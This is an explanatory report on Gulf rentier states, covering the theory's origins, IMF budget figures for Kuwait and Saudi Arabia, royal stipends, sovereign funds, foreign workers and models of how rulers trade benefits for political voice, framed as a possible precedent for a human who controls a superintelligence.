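# Rentier states that share wealth but not political power, and what they suggest about a controller of superintelligence

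## What is a rentier state?

A rentier state gets much of its income from rents that foreigners pay, so it depends little on taxing its own citizens. In economics, rent is income from a resource beyond the cost of producing it. Most of today's rentier states get their rents from oil and gas. The best known are the Arab monarchies of the Persian Gulf, where ruling families give citizens public jobs, housing, cheap fuel, schooling and health care but keep most or all political power.

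Rentier states raise the question of whether a ruler can share wealth generously for decades and still refuse to share power, and whether someone in control of a superintelligence would do the same. A superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, and its controller is the person or small group whose orders it carries out. Like an oil monarch, the controller would have an income that depends little on the work or taxes of the people they rule. This similarity makes the oil monarchies worth studying, but it is unclear how good a precedent they are, since nobody has yet controlled a superintelligence and the oil monarchies have been rich for less than a century.

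### Economic rent

The classical economists worked out the idea of rent from land and mines. Adam Smith argued that high wages or profits cause high prices, whereas high rent results from them. Hazem Beblawi, an economist who later became prime minister of Egypt, started from that passage in Smith when he applied the idea to oil in *The Rentier State in the Arab World* (1987).

If a barrel of oil sells for $70 and costs $10 to extract, the rent is $60. If the price drops to $40 and extraction still costs $10, the rent halves to $30, even though nobody in the producing country has worked any less.

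Now give the country an output of 2.5 million barrels a day and 1.5 million nationals, the people who hold its citizenship, as opposed to the foreign workers who live there:

- ($70 − $10) × 2.5 million barrels × 365 days = $54.75 billion a year
- $54.75 billion ÷ 1.5 million nationals = $36,500 per national a year

For a family of five, that comes to $182,500 a year before any wages. The inputs are round numbers chosen for illustration, and the result is the most the ruler could hand out from oil in that year. He may hand out far less, since the same money also pays for armies, palaces and investments abroad. If three million foreign residents are counted along with the 1.5 million nationals, the figure falls to about $12,200 per person.

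Rent per person is a better guide to a ruler's resources than oil's share of the economy, which researchers long preferred. The political scientist Michael Ross explained why in his 2013 review of the field, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*. If two countries with equal populations pump equal amounts of oil, the poorer one exports more of it because its people cannot afford to burn as much at home. Its economy is also smaller, so measuring exports against national income makes it look much more like an oil state than the other country. The most useful figure would be what governments actually collect, but Ross listed it among the hardest to get. The money arrives as royalties, company taxes, signing bonuses and payments from state oil firms, sometimes into separate accounts, and a government can hide part of it by undervaluing the fuel it sells to its own citizens.

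Beblawi used "rent" more loosely than "price minus cost". He defined it as the reward for owning any gift of nature, including location and climate, and a rentier as someone who takes a share of what others produce without helping to produce it. He granted that this was a caricature and that pure rent hardly exists, because nearly all income involves some effort. The narrower definition is useful because it lets one calculate rent.

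### How the definition developed

Lenin used "rentier state" early in the twentieth century as a term of abuse for European governments that lived on interest from loans to countries outside Europe. The modern meaning comes from Hossein Mahdavy's 1970 study of economic development in Iran. He defined a rentier state as one that receives substantial rents from foreign individuals, companies or governments. Oil was the main case, but the definition also covered fees for passage through the Suez Canal and for pipelines across a country's territory. Mahdavy dated the turning point for the Middle East to about 1950 to 1956, and argued that Iran's growth after those years differed in structure and sources from its growth in the decades before.

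Beblawi made the definition stricter in 1987 by setting four conditions:

- Rent predominates in the economy. Every economy contains some rent, so he left the threshold to judgement.
- The rent comes from abroad.
- Only a few people generate it, and the majority are busy distributing or spending it.
- The government is its main recipient.

Beblawi called the foreign origin of the rent crucial. Landlords who live on rents from inside the country need farmers, tenants or manufacturers to pay them, so there must be a productive class, which, one may add, has something to withhold. Rent from abroad can sustain a whole economy without such a class. His condition that only a few people generate the rent excludes countries that are merely well endowed. A country that lives on its beaches is not a rentier state in his sense if most of its people work in the hotels, restaurants and airports that serve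 tourists.

He thought the government's role follows from the small number of people involved. Whoever controls the rent has the economic power to seize political power, or else the existing rulers take over the rent without much disturbance. Either way, the same people end up controlling both the wealth and the government.

The Arab oil states of the 1980s easily met these conditions. By Beblawi's figures, oil supplied more than 90 per cent of their budget revenue and at least 95 per cent of exports, while its production and distribution employed 2 to 3 per cent of the labour force. Iraq today is similar. Using data from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the economist Ziad Daoud reports in *A Theory of Everything for the Middle East Political Economy* (2026) that crude oil makes up 97 per cent of Iraqi exports and 90 per cent of state income. The government employs about 40 per cent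 of the workforce and pays roughly double the private wage, which Daoud regards as a clumsy way of distributing oil money.

Giacomo Luciani, who edited the 1987 book with Beblawi, contrasted allocation states with production states in the title of his chapter (IAI, 1987). A production state has to raise its income from the domestic economy, mostly through taxes, so it has reason to want that economy to grow and reason to bargain with the people who pay. An allocation state receives its income from abroad, and its main economic task is to decide who gets what. Beblawi noticed the same thing in the Gulf budgets of his time, which listed spending but almost nothing that citizens had to contribute.

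Ross notes that Mahdavy and Beblawi both concluded from this that a government becomes less accountable to its citizens when it does not need to tax them. The definition does not depend on whether the evidence supports them, because a state can meet all four conditions whether or not oil keeps its ruler in place. Luciani has since said that he never intended rent to be the only explanation of how oil countries work.

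Accounts differ slightly over who deserves credit for the idea. The organisers of a workshop at the Gulf Research Meeting wrote, 25 years after the book, that neither of its editors had known of Mahdavy's article, but Beblawi's chapter cites it by page number. They also note that the political scientist Lisa Anderson was developing the idea in parallel and published on it in October 1987.

### Do the conditions still hold?

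Some scholars think the Gulf states are no longer rentier states. The Emirati academic Abdulkhaleq Abdulla argues that they are now "post-oil and post-rentier" because oil matters less to them, they have begun to levy taxes, and they own four of the world's largest sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds, in this case built from oil income). Daoud, using figures from late 2024, disputes all of this. The oil price the Gulf as a whole needs to cover its imports and the money foreign workers send home rose from $47 a barrel in 2016 to $64 in 2024. Taxes bring in less than 5 per cent of GDP, compared with about 25 per cent in advanced economies and over 15 per cent in emerging ones.

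His reply about the funds has the broadest implications. A fund that lives on dividends from overseas companies has a foreign source of income, employs very few citizens and pays its returns to the government. Those returns therefore qualify as rent just as oil revenue does, and will still qualify after the oil has gone. Daoud also counts foreign aid, canal revenue and land sales as rents, which brings in Jordan and Egypt. That may stretch the concept too far for this report, since Egypt's rents are spread over a vastly larger population. But the argument about funds seems right, and it establishes that a state is rentier because of how it gets its money, which is usually but not necessarily from oil.

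### The six Gulf monarchies

Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait, Qatar, Bahrain and Oman form the Gulf Cooperation Council. In each, a family, or in the Emirates a group of families, holds power by inheritance, and oil or gas paid for the modern state. Most have few nationals, but Saudi Arabia has many more, so its rent per head is lower than Qatar's.

All six rely on foreign labour, and in Qatar and the Emirates foreigners outnumber nationals several times over. Beblawi wrote that foreigners worked for what they earned while nationals received a share of the rent, and that citizenship itself became a financial asset. The law reserved many trades for nationals, so a foreigner who wanted to practise one needed a sponsor, a *kafil*, who lent his name in return for a cut of the proceeds. When the Kuwaiti government allotted each citizen shares in new companies, people who did not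 want theirs sold the right to them, handing over their citizenship certificates as proof of entitlement.

Beblawi wrote that foreign workers were "part of the labor force but not of the society". He also observed that restrictions on foreigners were tighter in the rich 1970s than in the leaner 1960s, under politicians of the left as well as the right. Nationals have a motive to keep foreigners out of citizenship, because each new citizen reduces the rent per head. So when writers call the Gulf states generous, they nearly always mean generous to nationals, who are a minority of the residents in some of these states.

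### Benefits and voice

Citizens may get benefits, voice or both from a state. Benefits are material and include money, public jobs, housing, subsidies, health care and schooling. Voice is a say in who rules and what the state decides, held as a right that the ruler cannot withdraw at will.

Kuwait in the early 1950s is a good example of a state that shared wealth but not power. Its ruler, Sheikh Abdullah al-Salim, decided to pass part of the oil rent on to the population, partly by having the state buy land from prominent families at prices that, according to Beblawi, bore hardly any relation to the market. Beblawi thought the aim was to give those families a stake in the new state. Qatar and the Emirates later copied the system. Saudi Arabia had done something similar earlier, when King Ibn Saud gave away land in the 1920s and 1930s, relying on revenue from the pilgrimage to Mecca, a rent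 that predates oil. The Kuwaiti families gained a great deal, but they depended on the sheikh's favour. He set the price, and the sales gave them no say in what he did next.

Later Gulf governments built free or nearly free public services, which Beblawi judged usually adequate and sometimes excellent. They have also become better at finding out what citizens want. *Rentier State Theory 50 years on* (2023), a literature review from United Arab Emirates University, cites Matthew Gray's description of the richer Gulf states as "responsive but undemocratic". Their rulers consult citizens, set up municipal councils and weak legislatures, and attend to basic needs, but allow no challenge to themselves. This responsiveness is worth having, but it doesn't give citizens a voice in government, because the ruler decides whether to listen.

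Not everyone accepts that the distinction matters so much. The same review quotes S. Hasan, who in 2022 described the Gulf states as "outcome-focused" democracies, in which government for the people stands in for the procedures of government by them. On this view, citizens lose little by not voting if the state gives them what they would have voted for. That is true only as long as ruler and citizens want the same things. The arrangement offers citizens nothing when they disagree with the ruler, and a definition of voice has to cover that case.

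Benefits and voice can come together, separately or not at all:

| | Most citizens get substantial benefits | Most citizens get little |
|---|---|---|
| **Citizens have voice** | Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil | A poor democracy, whose voters can dismiss a government that has little to give them |
| **Citizens lack voice** | Qatar, where the state provides for nationals and the emir's family rules | Equatorial Guinea, where a ruling family has kept most of the oil wealth within a small circle |

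The four cases are illustrations and don't show how common each combination is. Both scales are also matters of degree, and Kuwait, where a ruling family governed for decades alongside an elected parliament, fits none of the boxes well. Even so, the table shows that oil wealth does not by itself bring benefits to the population. Qatar and Equatorial Guinea have both had oil wealth and rulers whom nobody could vote out, but they have treated their citizens very differently. Good benefits also don't show that people have any power. A Norwegian and a Qatari national can both expect the state to pay for their schooling and medical care. If the government decides to stop paying, the Norwegian can help vote it out of office, while the Qatari can petition the emir.

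## How much of the oil money reaches citizens?

Part of the Gulf's oil money enters the state budget and reaches nationals as salaries, cheap energy, housing and services. Part goes to the ruling family, and the rest goes into investment funds that the ruler controls. Governments publish a fair amount about their budgets, much less about the funds and almost nothing about the families, so nobody can say exactly how much reaches citizens in any Gulf state.

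Kuwait comes closest. Between April 2024 and March 2025 the Kuwaiti state and its funds took in about 36.7 billion dinars ($119 billion), 93 per cent of it from oil and investments. The government spent about 63 per cent of this income, mostly on pay, and the rest stayed in the funds. These proportions are IMF staff estimates from *Kuwait 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2026), a regular review of the country's economy. They describe Kuwait before the war that began in late February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Kuwait's tankers can leave the Gulf only through the Strait of Hormuz. Iranian strikes disrupted shipping there and damaged energy facilities in the Gulf, according to Zawya's *IMF says Saudi economy holding up during Iran war*.

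### State jobs

Kuwaitis receive their share of the oil money mainly through state jobs. About 80 per cent of employed Kuwaitis work for the government, which offers them more security, shorter hours and 40 to 60 per cent more pay than comparable private jobs. The government has not revised basic civil service pay for decades. Ministries instead add allowances, of about 60 types, which now make up as much as 70 per cent of salaries. Promotion depends more on length of service than on performance.

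The IMF puts the public pay bill, including allowances, at over 31 per cent of GDP, the highest share in the Gulf, but its table of government accounts lists only 19.8 per cent as compensation of employees. The difference almost exactly matches the 5.6 billion dinars that the table lists as "grants", which probably pay the staff of public bodies outside the ministries. The 2026/27 budget supports this explanation. The Saudi newspaper Okaz reports that it allocates 15.8 billion dinars to salaries and similar expenses, which equals the sum of the IMF's projections for compensation and grants that year.

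Kuwait drew up that budget before the war. Salaries and subsidies together take 76 per cent of the planned spending, according to The Times Kuwait's *Kuwait approves 2026/2027 budget; deficit set to surge to 9.8 billion dinars*. The government expected to earn 12.8 billion dinars from oil, less than it planned to pay its employees.

Only part of a civil servant's salary is a transfer, because the employee does some work for it. If the salary is 50 per cent more than a private firm would pay for the same job, a third of it is a transfer. Across the IMF's range of 40 to 60 per cent for this premium, the transfer is 29 to 38 per cent of pay, or 4.4 to 5.7 billion dinars in 2024/25. The real amount is probably larger, because the IMF's chart of the premium leaves out allowances and the state may have created some posts mainly to employ people. Kuwait spends more on staff than any of its neighbours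 but trails them in government effectiveness and education.

Sharing oil money through jobs also spreads it unevenly. A family with three members on the state payroll gets three oil-funded salaries, while a family with none has to rely on subsidies and services.

### Energy, housing and public services

The IMF estimates that energy subsidies cost Kuwait 7 per cent of GDP in 2024, again the highest share in the Gulf. Electricity accounts for 5.5 points of that. The electricity ministry buys fuel from the state oil company at close to world market prices, then sells power for a small fraction of what it costs to produce. Some customers don't pay even that. The loss does not appear in the budget, so the IMF estimated it. Petrol is subsidised in a similar way, but the budget does show the difference between what the oil ministry pays and what drivers pay.

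The price per unit of electricity does not rise with consumption, so a household that uses more power gets a larger subsidy. A rich family cooling a large villa therefore receives more oil money through this subsidy than a poor family in a small house.

Housing ties Kuwaitis to the state more closely than any other benefit. The state owns around 95 per cent of the land and largely bars private developers from building homes for sale to citizens. Banks cannot yet offer mortgages, although a planned law will let them. Families who want a house usually apply for a government plot or villa and finance it with an interest-free loan from a state bank. The scheme costs the state about 4 per cent of GDP a year, including the revenue it forgoes by not selling the land.

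More than 105,000 families are waiting for a house. If they average four members, that is about 420,000 people, or more than a quarter of all nationals. The government plans 185,000 new homes but expects only 5,000 of them within the next few years. So the right to a house is worth much less to a young couple than it was to their parents, who may have got theirs when the queue was shorter.

Spending on health care and schooling is harder to measure because the IMF's table sorts Kuwaiti spending by type, such as pay, goods or subsidies, rather than by purpose. The pay bill includes the salaries of teachers and nurses, but the table gives no total for hospitals or schools.

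### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia has to spread its oil money over many more people than Kuwait does. Its 2026 budget plans spending of 1,313 billion riyals ($350 billion) and revenue of 1,147 billion, according to KPMG's *Saudi Arabia Budget Report 2026*. About 19.6 million of its 35.3 million residents are nationals, so planned spending is roughly $18,000 per national, compared with about $50,000 in Kuwait in 2024/25. The gap in rent is proportionally larger. Saudi non-tax revenue, most of which comes from oil, is about $10,000 per national, while Kuwait's oil revenue alone was about $42,000.

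Pay for state employees appears to take 584 billion riyals, or 44 per cent of the Saudi budget. Health and social development appear to receive about 259 billion and education about 202 billion, but much of that is also pay and is already counted in the 584 billion. Taxes supply 36 per cent of planned revenue, so some of what Saudis receive from the state is money that they, their employers or foreign residents have paid in.

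The Saudi state also relies less on hiring than Kuwait does. In its 2025 review of the country, the IMF found that public recruitment was slowing under a partial freeze, while private employment grew by 12 per cent in 2024. Unemployment among nationals fell to a record low of 7 per cent. The government also pays cash to households through two programmes, the Citizen's Account, which now excludes wealthier applicants, and Damaan, for people on low incomes. It subsidises fuel by compensating Aramco, the state oil company, for selling it at home below the world price. These subsidies cost 3.5 per cent of GDP in 2024, down from 4.4 per cent in 2023.

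The war has so far increased the Saudi government's revenue, because the kingdom can pipe oil across the peninsula to the Red Sea and higher prices have more than made up for the barrels it could not ship. Even so, in July the IMF (2026) projected that the government would keep spending more than it takes in, with revenue of 23.5 per cent of GDP in 2026 and spending of 27.2 per cent.

### What the ruling families take

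Kuwait's constitution requires a law to fix the emir's annual allowance when he comes to the throne. In 2006 parliament raised it from 8 million dinars to 50 million, which is about 0.2 per cent of what the government spent in 2024/25, or $110 for each national. But the ruling family, the Al Sabah, also hold ministries, land and businesses, and no public account adds up what they earn from them.

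The best evidence of what the Saudi royal family receives is a 1996 cable from the US embassy in Riyadh, which became public through WikiLeaks in 2011. The embassy reported that a government office paid every member of the family a monthly stipend. Distant relatives got about $800 a month, and the surviving sons of Ibn Saud, the kingdom's founder, got up to $270,000. Family members also received extra payments for getting married and building palaces. The embassy put the total at about $2 billion a year, out of a state budget of about $40 billion.

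The embassy thought the richest princes got most of their money from sources other than the stipends. A few senior princes controlled large programmes that the finance ministry did not supervise. Others borrowed from banks without repaying, or took land and resold it to the government. The embassy also recorded a claim that five or six princes received the revenue from a million barrels of oil a day. At the 1996 price of about $20 a barrel, that would have been about $7 billion a year before costs, more than three times the whole stipend bill.

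This evidence is thirty years old and comes from diplomats relying on what Saudis told them. Mohammed bin Salman, the crown prince, has since taken power away from many of his relatives, but it is not publicly known whether he has cut or raised their stipends. The rulers of Qatar and Abu Dhabi do not publish what their families cost either. The diplomats' accounts suggest only that stipends took 5 per cent of the Saudi budget in the mid-1990s and that an unknown sum, possibly much larger, reached the family outside the budget.

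### Who controls the savings?

Daoud notes that the Kuwait Investment Authority, the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority and Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) each managed nearly a trillion dollars by late 2024.

In Saudi Arabia, Mohammed bin Salman is prime minister, chairs the PIF's board, and chairs the council of ministers' economic committee, which supervises the fund. By 2024 the government had moved 16 per cent of Aramco's shares to the PIF and its companies, so the dividends on those shares now go to the fund without entering the budget. In Abu Dhabi the ruler put one of his brothers, Sheikh Tahnoon, in charge of the Investment Authority in 2023 and another, Sheikh Mansour, in charge of Mubadala, a smaller state fund.

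Kuwait's arrangement is less personal. The finance minister chairs the Investment Authority's board, which also includes the oil minister, the governor of the central bank and several private citizens. The emir appoints the prime minister, who picks the ministers. The authority manages a general reserve that covers budget deficits and a Future Generations Fund meant for the time after oil. It does not publish the size of either, and officials who disclose it face punishment under Kuwaiti law. The IMF therefore uses an estimate from Global SWF, a firm that tracks such funds, of 640 per cent of GDP at the end of 2025. That is about a trillion dollars, which would be some $670,000 for each national.

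There is a good case for counting these savings as shared. They keep some of the oil money for people not yet born, and they also protect the living. When Iraq occupied Kuwait in 1990 and oil income stopped, Kuwait's foreign investments supported the government in exile and Kuwaitis who had fled, and later helped pay for rebuilding the country.

But Kuwaitis can't draw on the fund or find out officially how much is in it, and its income does not appear in the budget. The IMF estimates that the investments earned 12.9 billion dinars in 2024/25, nearly twelve times the budget deficit of 1.1 billion. The government still chose to borrow in 2025, selling bonds worth almost 12 per cent of GDP at home and abroad. It may have had sensible reasons, such as developing a local bond market and refilling the general reserve, but it made the decision alone, and it alone decides whether to spend the savings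 on citizens. The government paid only 0.1 billion dinars into the fund for future generations between 2021 and 2025, according to the IMF. The law once reserved a tenth of state revenue for that fund each year, but since 2020 the government has had to pay in only in years of surplus.

The IMF also calculated how much the Kuwaiti government could spend while dividing the oil wealth evenly between current and future nationals. In 2025 the government exceeded that level by 9.1 per cent of GDP. Current nationals are getting more than an equal share, and their grandchildren will depend on a fund they cannot inspect.

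The PIF is even harder to class as savings, because it spends much of its money inside the kingdom. In 2016 the crown prince wanted dividends from foreign holdings to become the main source of state revenue, but the fund now plans to keep about 80 per cent of its portfolio in Saudi investments, according to The National (2026). The IMF expected it to put at least $40 billion a year into the domestic economy, which equals about a ninth of the state budget but does not go through it. Saudis may gain jobs and new districts from this spending, though some projects may fail. The crown prince chooses which to build, and the IMF has advised the fund to be more selective and leave more to private firms.

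Domestic investment also matters for the rentier argument because the more the PIF invests at home, the more its income depends on the people living there. A hotel or factory in Riyadh needs staff and customers, whereas an oil well earns money whether or not Saudis do any work.

Oil money can reasonably be said to reach citizens if they receive it or can enforce a claim to it. Salaries and houses meet this test, but money in the Gulf funds does not, however responsibly it is invested, because the ruler can decide to use it for something else. In Norway, by contrast, parliament votes on how much to take from the oil fund.

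### Kuwait's money per national

The table below divides the IMF's figures for 2024/25 by 1.5 million nationals, rounded from Kuwait's population register, and uses an exchange rate of $3.25 to the dinar. If there were 1.6 million nationals, each amount would be about 6 per cent lower. Al Majalla's *Kuwait's budget deficit shrinks without public spending cuts* lists nearly the same sums from Kuwait's final accounts for oil revenue, ministry pay and total spending.

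| Kuwait, April 2024 to March 2025 | Billion dinars | Dollars per national |
|---|---|---|
| **Income** | | |
| Oil revenue | 19.4 | 42,000 |
| Profits transferred from state bodies, mainly the oil company | 1.7 | 3,700 |
| Investment income of the funds (estimate) | 12.9 | 28,000 |
| Taxes, fees and other income | 2.7 | 5,900 |
| **Total income** | **36.7** | **79,500** |
| **Where it goes** | | |
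| Pay in the main accounts | 9.7 | 21,000 |
| Grants, probably mostly pay | 5.6 | 12,100 |
| Goods and services | 3.4 | 7,400 |
| Subsidies that the budget records | 1.1 | 2,400 |
| Social benefits | 0.8 | 1,700 |
| Other running costs | 1.5 | 3,300 |
| Building and equipment | 1.1 | 2,400 |
| Left in the funds after covering the budget deficit | 13.6 | 29,500 |
| **Parts the accounts do not separate** | | |
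| Emir's allowance (within the spending above) | 0.05 | 110 |
| Other income of the ruling family | Unknown | Unknown |
| Health care and schooling (within pay and goods) | Unknown | Unknown |

The columns do not add up exactly because of rounding. The oil revenue may include some production costs, so it is slightly more than pure rent. The subsidy line is far below the IMF's estimate of 7 per cent of GDP for energy subsidies, because most of the cost of cheap electricity is recorded as a ministry's fuel purchases or not recorded at all.

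Spending comes to about $50,000 per national, or $250,000 for a family of five. No Kuwaiti family receives anything like that in cash, because the total includes the army, the roads and the salaries of the state's foreign employees. The money most likely to have reached households is pay, recorded subsidies and social benefits, which come to about $37,000 per national, or 47 per cent of all the income in the table. Some of that went to foreign households.

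Roughly half of Kuwait's income reaches people fairly directly, over a third stays in the funds, and the rest pays for running the state. Kuwait has few nationals and shares more than most oil states, so the fraction that reaches people is probably smaller elsewhere. Kuwait's transfer is still large, since even the $37,000 is more than its GDP per resident, which was about $32,000 in 2024.

### The residents who are left out

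That comparison is possible only because two thirds of Kuwait's residents are not citizens. Divided among all five million residents, the same government spending falls from $50,000 to $15,000 a head. Both figures mislead a little, because foreigners use the roads and the cheap electricity, and some work for the state, but the large benefits are for nationals only. The government reserves its housing for citizens, and most foreigners rent flats in the commercial districts. The IMF finds that foreigners fill the vast majority of private jobs, where pay is lower, hours are longer and employers can dismiss people more easily.

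Foreigners make up most of the workforce in the Gulf as a whole, and more than nine in ten workers in Qatar, but they have no claim on the oil. Governments have also begun to recover money from them. According to Daoud, the Saudi crown prince defended new taxes as a way to collect money from foreigners and spend it on Saudis, and in 2024 Kuwait was planning to raise the price of petrol for foreigners alone.

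This exclusion makes the Gulf states look more generous than they are, because their reputation rests on what they do for nationals. If a European government gave free housing only to the grandchildren of people born in the country, few people would call it generous to its residents.

The economist Glen Weyl has argued that the Gulf monarchies do more per citizen to reduce global inequality than the rich democracies, because they let in so many poor workers. These workers choose to come, and most earn several times what they could at home. In 2024 they sent $45.7 billion out of Saudi Arabia, about 5 per cent of all remittances in the world. Weyl's sums may be right, and admitting foreign workers does a great deal of good, but it gives them no share of the oil rent. Their remittances come out of wages, and a worker who loses the job usually has to leave. The $45.7 billion works out at about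 $2,900 for each foreign resident, against $18,000 of state spending for each Saudi.

Reliable figures on inequality within individual Gulf states are scarce because their governments rarely release the household surveys and tax records that researchers use elsewhere. Facundo Alvaredo, Lydia Assouad and Thomas Piketty estimated in 2019 that the richest tenth of people in the Middle East received 64 per cent of the region's income, compared with 47 per cent in the United States and 37 per cent in western Europe. Much of that concentration reflects the gap between rich oil states and populous poor ones such as Egypt, so the estimate does not show how fairly Kuwait treats its own citizens. Surveys that leave out labourers in company dormitories understate inequality, and no survey can capture princely incomes that the state keeps secret.

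## How can money take the place of political rights?

Gulf nationals could in principle have both a salary from the state and a vote, as Norwegian civil servants do. An explanation of why most have only the salary has to show how oil income weakens the demand for political rights or helps the ruler refuse it. Specialists on the Middle East had already proposed several explanations when Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, separated them into distinct mechanisms, five if each is counted separately. A ruler may benefit from all of them at once.

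### Low taxes

A ruler who lives on taxes needs his subjects' cooperation. They can hide income, delay payment or refuse it, and sending soldiers to collect the money is expensive. Historians of early modern England and France have argued that demands for representation grew out of this dependence, as taxpayers wanted a say in return when the king sought more revenue. A ruler who lives on oil exports doesn't depend on his subjects for revenue.

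Ross cites two studies that fit this account. Jill Crystal found that the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar became less accountable to their merchants after the discovery of oil. Laurie Brand studied Jordan, which relied on foreign aid and on money sent home by workers abroad, and argued that pressure for political representation grew when both declined in the 1980s.

John Waterbury, another specialist on the Middle East, accepted that harsh taxation had provoked revolts there, especially in the countryside, but saw little evidence that taxpayers had gone on to demand that governments account for how they spent the money. Ross's own figures give Waterbury some support, since the link between taxes and democracy faded once Ross allowed two or three years for the effect to appear.

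Waterbury's objection is stronger against the idea that taxes make people angry enough to want democracy than against the idea that taxpayers have power because they can withhold money. English parliaments won concessions because kings struggled to raise money without them. Equally angry taxpayers would have achieved less if the king had owned an oil field. If that is right, the kind of tax matters too. A sales tax that shops add to every bill is hard to refuse, so it gives the people who pay it little to bargain with.

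### Spending

A ruler can also use oil money to satisfy people who might otherwise demand a share in government. Ross cites studies that found this in Saudi Arabia and Libya, and in Mexico, where the oil boom of the 1970s helped prop up one-party rule. Autocrats without oil buy support too, but oil rulers have bigger budgets and fewer people who can restrict how they use them.

Government spending may keep people quiet by making them content or by making them afraid of losing what they have. The fear probably lasts longer, because people get used to a free house or a secure job and stop feeling grateful for it, but they can still fear losing it. Most Kuwaiti families, for instance, have a state salary that the government could stop. Whether rulers distribute money in order to create this dependence is a separate question.

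### Fewer independent groups

Opposition movements need organisations with their own money and members. Ross distinguishes two ways in which oil might prevent such organisations from forming. The first is by keeping business owners dependent on the state. Barrington Moore had argued that an independent class of business owners helped bring democracy to England and France. In an oil state, a contractor who gets his land, licences and customers from the government would risk losing them if he financed its opponents. The second is by weakening the civic associations that lie between the family and the state, which Robert Putnam thought make government more democratic. Scholars have reported that oil money weakened either independent business owners or civic associations in Algeria, Libya, Tunisia, Iran, Iraq and the Gulf states.

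Scholars disagree about whether governments meant to weaken civil society. Ruth First saw no consistent policy against business owners in Libya. She thought they had trouble growing because the state ran its own ventures and had links with foreign capital. Kiren Aziz Chaudhry argued that Middle Eastern governments in the 1970s deliberately destroyed independent institutions and set up new ones to serve their own aims. If First's explanation applies more widely, a well-meaning ruler could weaken civil society just by providing everything himself, because people who get good clinics, schools and jobs from the state have less reason to organise.

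This is the hardest of the five mechanisms to test. Ross had no good international figures on independent groups, so he used the size of government relative to the economy as a rough substitute. A large government may also affect democracy in other ways.

### Security forces

Citizens of an oil state may want democracy as much as people elsewhere, but their ruler can afford more soldiers and police. The shah of Iran spent much of his country's oil wealth on the military before 1979. The government of the Republic of Congo used its oil revenues from the 1990s to build up the army and train a special presidential guard. Ross suggests that rulers arm themselves partly out of self-interest and partly because oil causes conflicts, for example when it lies under the land of an ethnic minority.

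In his data, oil exporters did spend a larger share of their national income on the military, and ethnic tension did not explain why. But they did not have more soldiers relative to their workforce. A ruler who can buy weapons with oil money still depends on soldiers to use them, and a large military budget did not save the shah. Iran's army was big and well equipped, but in February 1979 its commanders declared themselves neutral and the monarchy fell.

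### Growth without industry

Many political scientists believe that economic growth leads to democracy because it changes society. Ronald Inglehart singled out two changes. People get more education, which makes them better at organising and communicating, and they move into specialised jobs, where they get used to thinking for themselves and acquire skills that elites need. Oil can make a country rich without the change in jobs, because producing it takes so few people. On this account, oil wealth can hold back democracy even if the ruler does nothing.

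Ross found that countries with more of their workers in industry tended to be more democratic, but school and college enrolment made no detectable difference. One explanation he offers is that oil governments can pay for schools and hospitals without creating the kind of economy that usually comes with them, so people get the services without gaining bargaining power. But his evidence that oil keeps people out of industrial jobs was weak.

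The Gulf is probably an extreme case because its nationals do so little private-sector work. Strikers in construction, shipping or retail would be foreigners, whom the government can deport. Nationals could strike in the ministries, which would be inconvenient but would not interrupt oil sales.

Of the five mechanisms, only spending clearly requires the ruler to be generous to the public. He can leave people untaxed, pay his soldiers and rule over an economy without factories while keeping nearly all the money. So Ross's list may explain how oil rulers stay in power, but it does much less to explain why some of them share their wealth.

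### The authoritarian bargain

In *The Logic of Authoritarian Bargains* (2009), Raj Desai, Anders Olofsgård and Tarik Yousef suggest that a ruler shares wealth with citizens to prevent an uprising. In an authoritarian bargain, citizens of an autocracy accept benefits instead of a say in government. Such a bargain doesn't depend on oil. Mexico's ruling party gave organised labour many benefits, and in return the unions supported restrictions on political freedom.

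The model has a ruler and N citizens who all want the same things. The ruler controls rents of R and decides how much to hand over, S, and which policy to follow, x. If he faced no danger, he would keep all the rents and choose the policy he likes best. Citizens want more money and a policy closer to their own preference. For both sides, each extra dollar is worth less than the one before.

Citizens compare the ruler's offer with an uprising that has a probability p of succeeding. If it succeeds, they divide all the rents among themselves and set the policy they want. If it fails, they get no money and have to live with the ruler's favourite policy. They accept the offer when

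value of S/N + value of x ≥ p × (value of R/N + value of citizens' ideal policy) + (1 − p) × value of ruler's ideal policy

The ruler looks for the mixture of money and political influence that satisfies this condition at the least loss to the ruler. Money and influence are substitutes because citizens will accept more of one in place of some of the other.

In the model, higher rents lead a ruler to give people more money, but they may raise or lower the influence he concedes. Higher rents make the state a bigger prize for rebels, which pushes him to offer more of both. They also mean that he misses each dollar less, so he is more willing to satisfy people with money instead of changing his policies. Influence falls if this second effect is larger.

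With a larger population, each dollar the ruler spends does less for any one person, so offering influence becomes more attractive relative to paying people. But rebels would also have to split the rents among more people, so they have less to gain. If an uprising becomes more likely to succeed, the ruler has to provide both more money and more influence.

Desai and colleagues tested the model on 80 non-democratic states between 1975 and 1999. Governments with more non-tax revenue, their measure of rents, spent more on welfare and allowed fewer political rights. Unstable regimes expanded rights but cut welfare, contrary to the model's prediction that both would rise. The Gulf doesn't fit neatly either. Kuwait has much more rent per national than Saudi Arabia, yet for decades Kuwait had an elected parliament and Saudi Arabia did not.

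### A worked example

The arithmetic is easier to follow in a simplified version. Assume that one unit of money is worth as much to citizens as one unit of voice, however much they already have. Assume also that revolt has a fixed cost, such as deaths and lost income. The original model has no such cost, and revolt is risky there only because it may fail. Citizens then stay quiet if

benefits + voice ≥ what revolt would bring − what revolt would cost

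If revolt would bring 30 and cost 10, the ruler has to provide 20. What he does next depends on his rents and on his ability to make revolt more costly:

| | Rents | Revolt would bring | Revolt would cost | Ruler must give | What he can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich ruler | 100 | 30 | 10 | 20 | Pay 20 in money, keep 80 and concede no voice |
| Poor ruler | 15 | 30 | 10 | 20 | Pay up to 15 in money and concede voice worth at least 5 |
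| Ruler with strong security forces | Any | 30 | 30 | 0 | Give nothing |

The poor ruler would have to offer voice worth more than 5 if he wanted to keep any money. If he kept 10, he could pay only 5 and would need to offer voice worth 15.

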